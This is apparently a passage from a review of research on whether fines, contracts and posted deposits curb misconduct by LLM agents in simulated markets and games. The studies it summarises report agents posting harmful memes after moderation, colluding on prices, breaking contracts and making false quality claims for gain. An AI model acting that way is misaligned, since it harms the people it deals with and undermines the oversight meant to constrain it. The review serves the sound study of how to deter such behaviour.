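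In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models competed for points by posting memes. After a moderator removed a model's post, the model chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time, compared with 34.5% after a round without a removal. The models that post the most harmful memes also have the most posts removed, so this difference doesn't show that penalties encourage harm. In a separate test, telling models that they had to earn enough to survive increased harmful choices by about 15 percentage points on average, even though harmful memes earned less on average. A deposit that brings an agent close to ruin might therefore make it more likely to cause harm.

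The evidence on fines for price-fixing is mixed. In *Institutional AI* (2026), a system of warnings, fines and suspensions, which issued 427 fines over 90 runs, substantially reduced collusion among simulated sellers. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), fines had only a minor effect, but they amounted to a few percent of profits, so colluding may have remained worthwhile. The two studies also used different market games.

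Penalties can fail to improve cooperation in other settings too. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested a game in which four agents each decided how much to contribute to a common fund and could punish one another. Such punishment sustains cooperation among people, but it didn't increase the agents' contributions at any model size.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested contracts in a simulated market with 18 agents. An agent that broke a contract had to pay its victim 6 points, twice the value of one unit of goods. Agents still broke 708 of 3,330 contracts, and they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could communicate but had no formal contracts. The most successful arrangement was a neutral mediator that carried out trades for both sides, which left the agents less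 opportunity to cheat.

### Stakes posted in advance

A stake may be useful even if it doesn't improve a program's work. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet fictional money on their answers. Their accuracy rose slightly, possibly by chance, but about 99% of the answers backed by bets of at least 40,000 coins were right. The size of the deposit a program offers might therefore help a client judge how likely it is to do the job correctly. Deposits would probably stop being informative if programs learned that larger ones won them more jobs.

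*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) comes closest to testing the deposits discussed here. Its sellers, run by GPT-4o, can lock up $8 to back a claim that their product is high quality. A false claim earns them an extra $6, but they lose the $8 if a buyer pays $1 to challenge the claim and succeeds. By the formula for a single breach, the deposit deters lying only if buyers successfully challenge at least three in four false claims.

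None of these experiments compares a deposit with an equal charge collected later. The main difference is that a later charge may be impossible to collect, and most simulations would miss this because the experimenter can always deduct the points. A fair test would let agents spend or hide their earnings before the later charge was due, and would measure both how many tasks they finished and how often they cheated.
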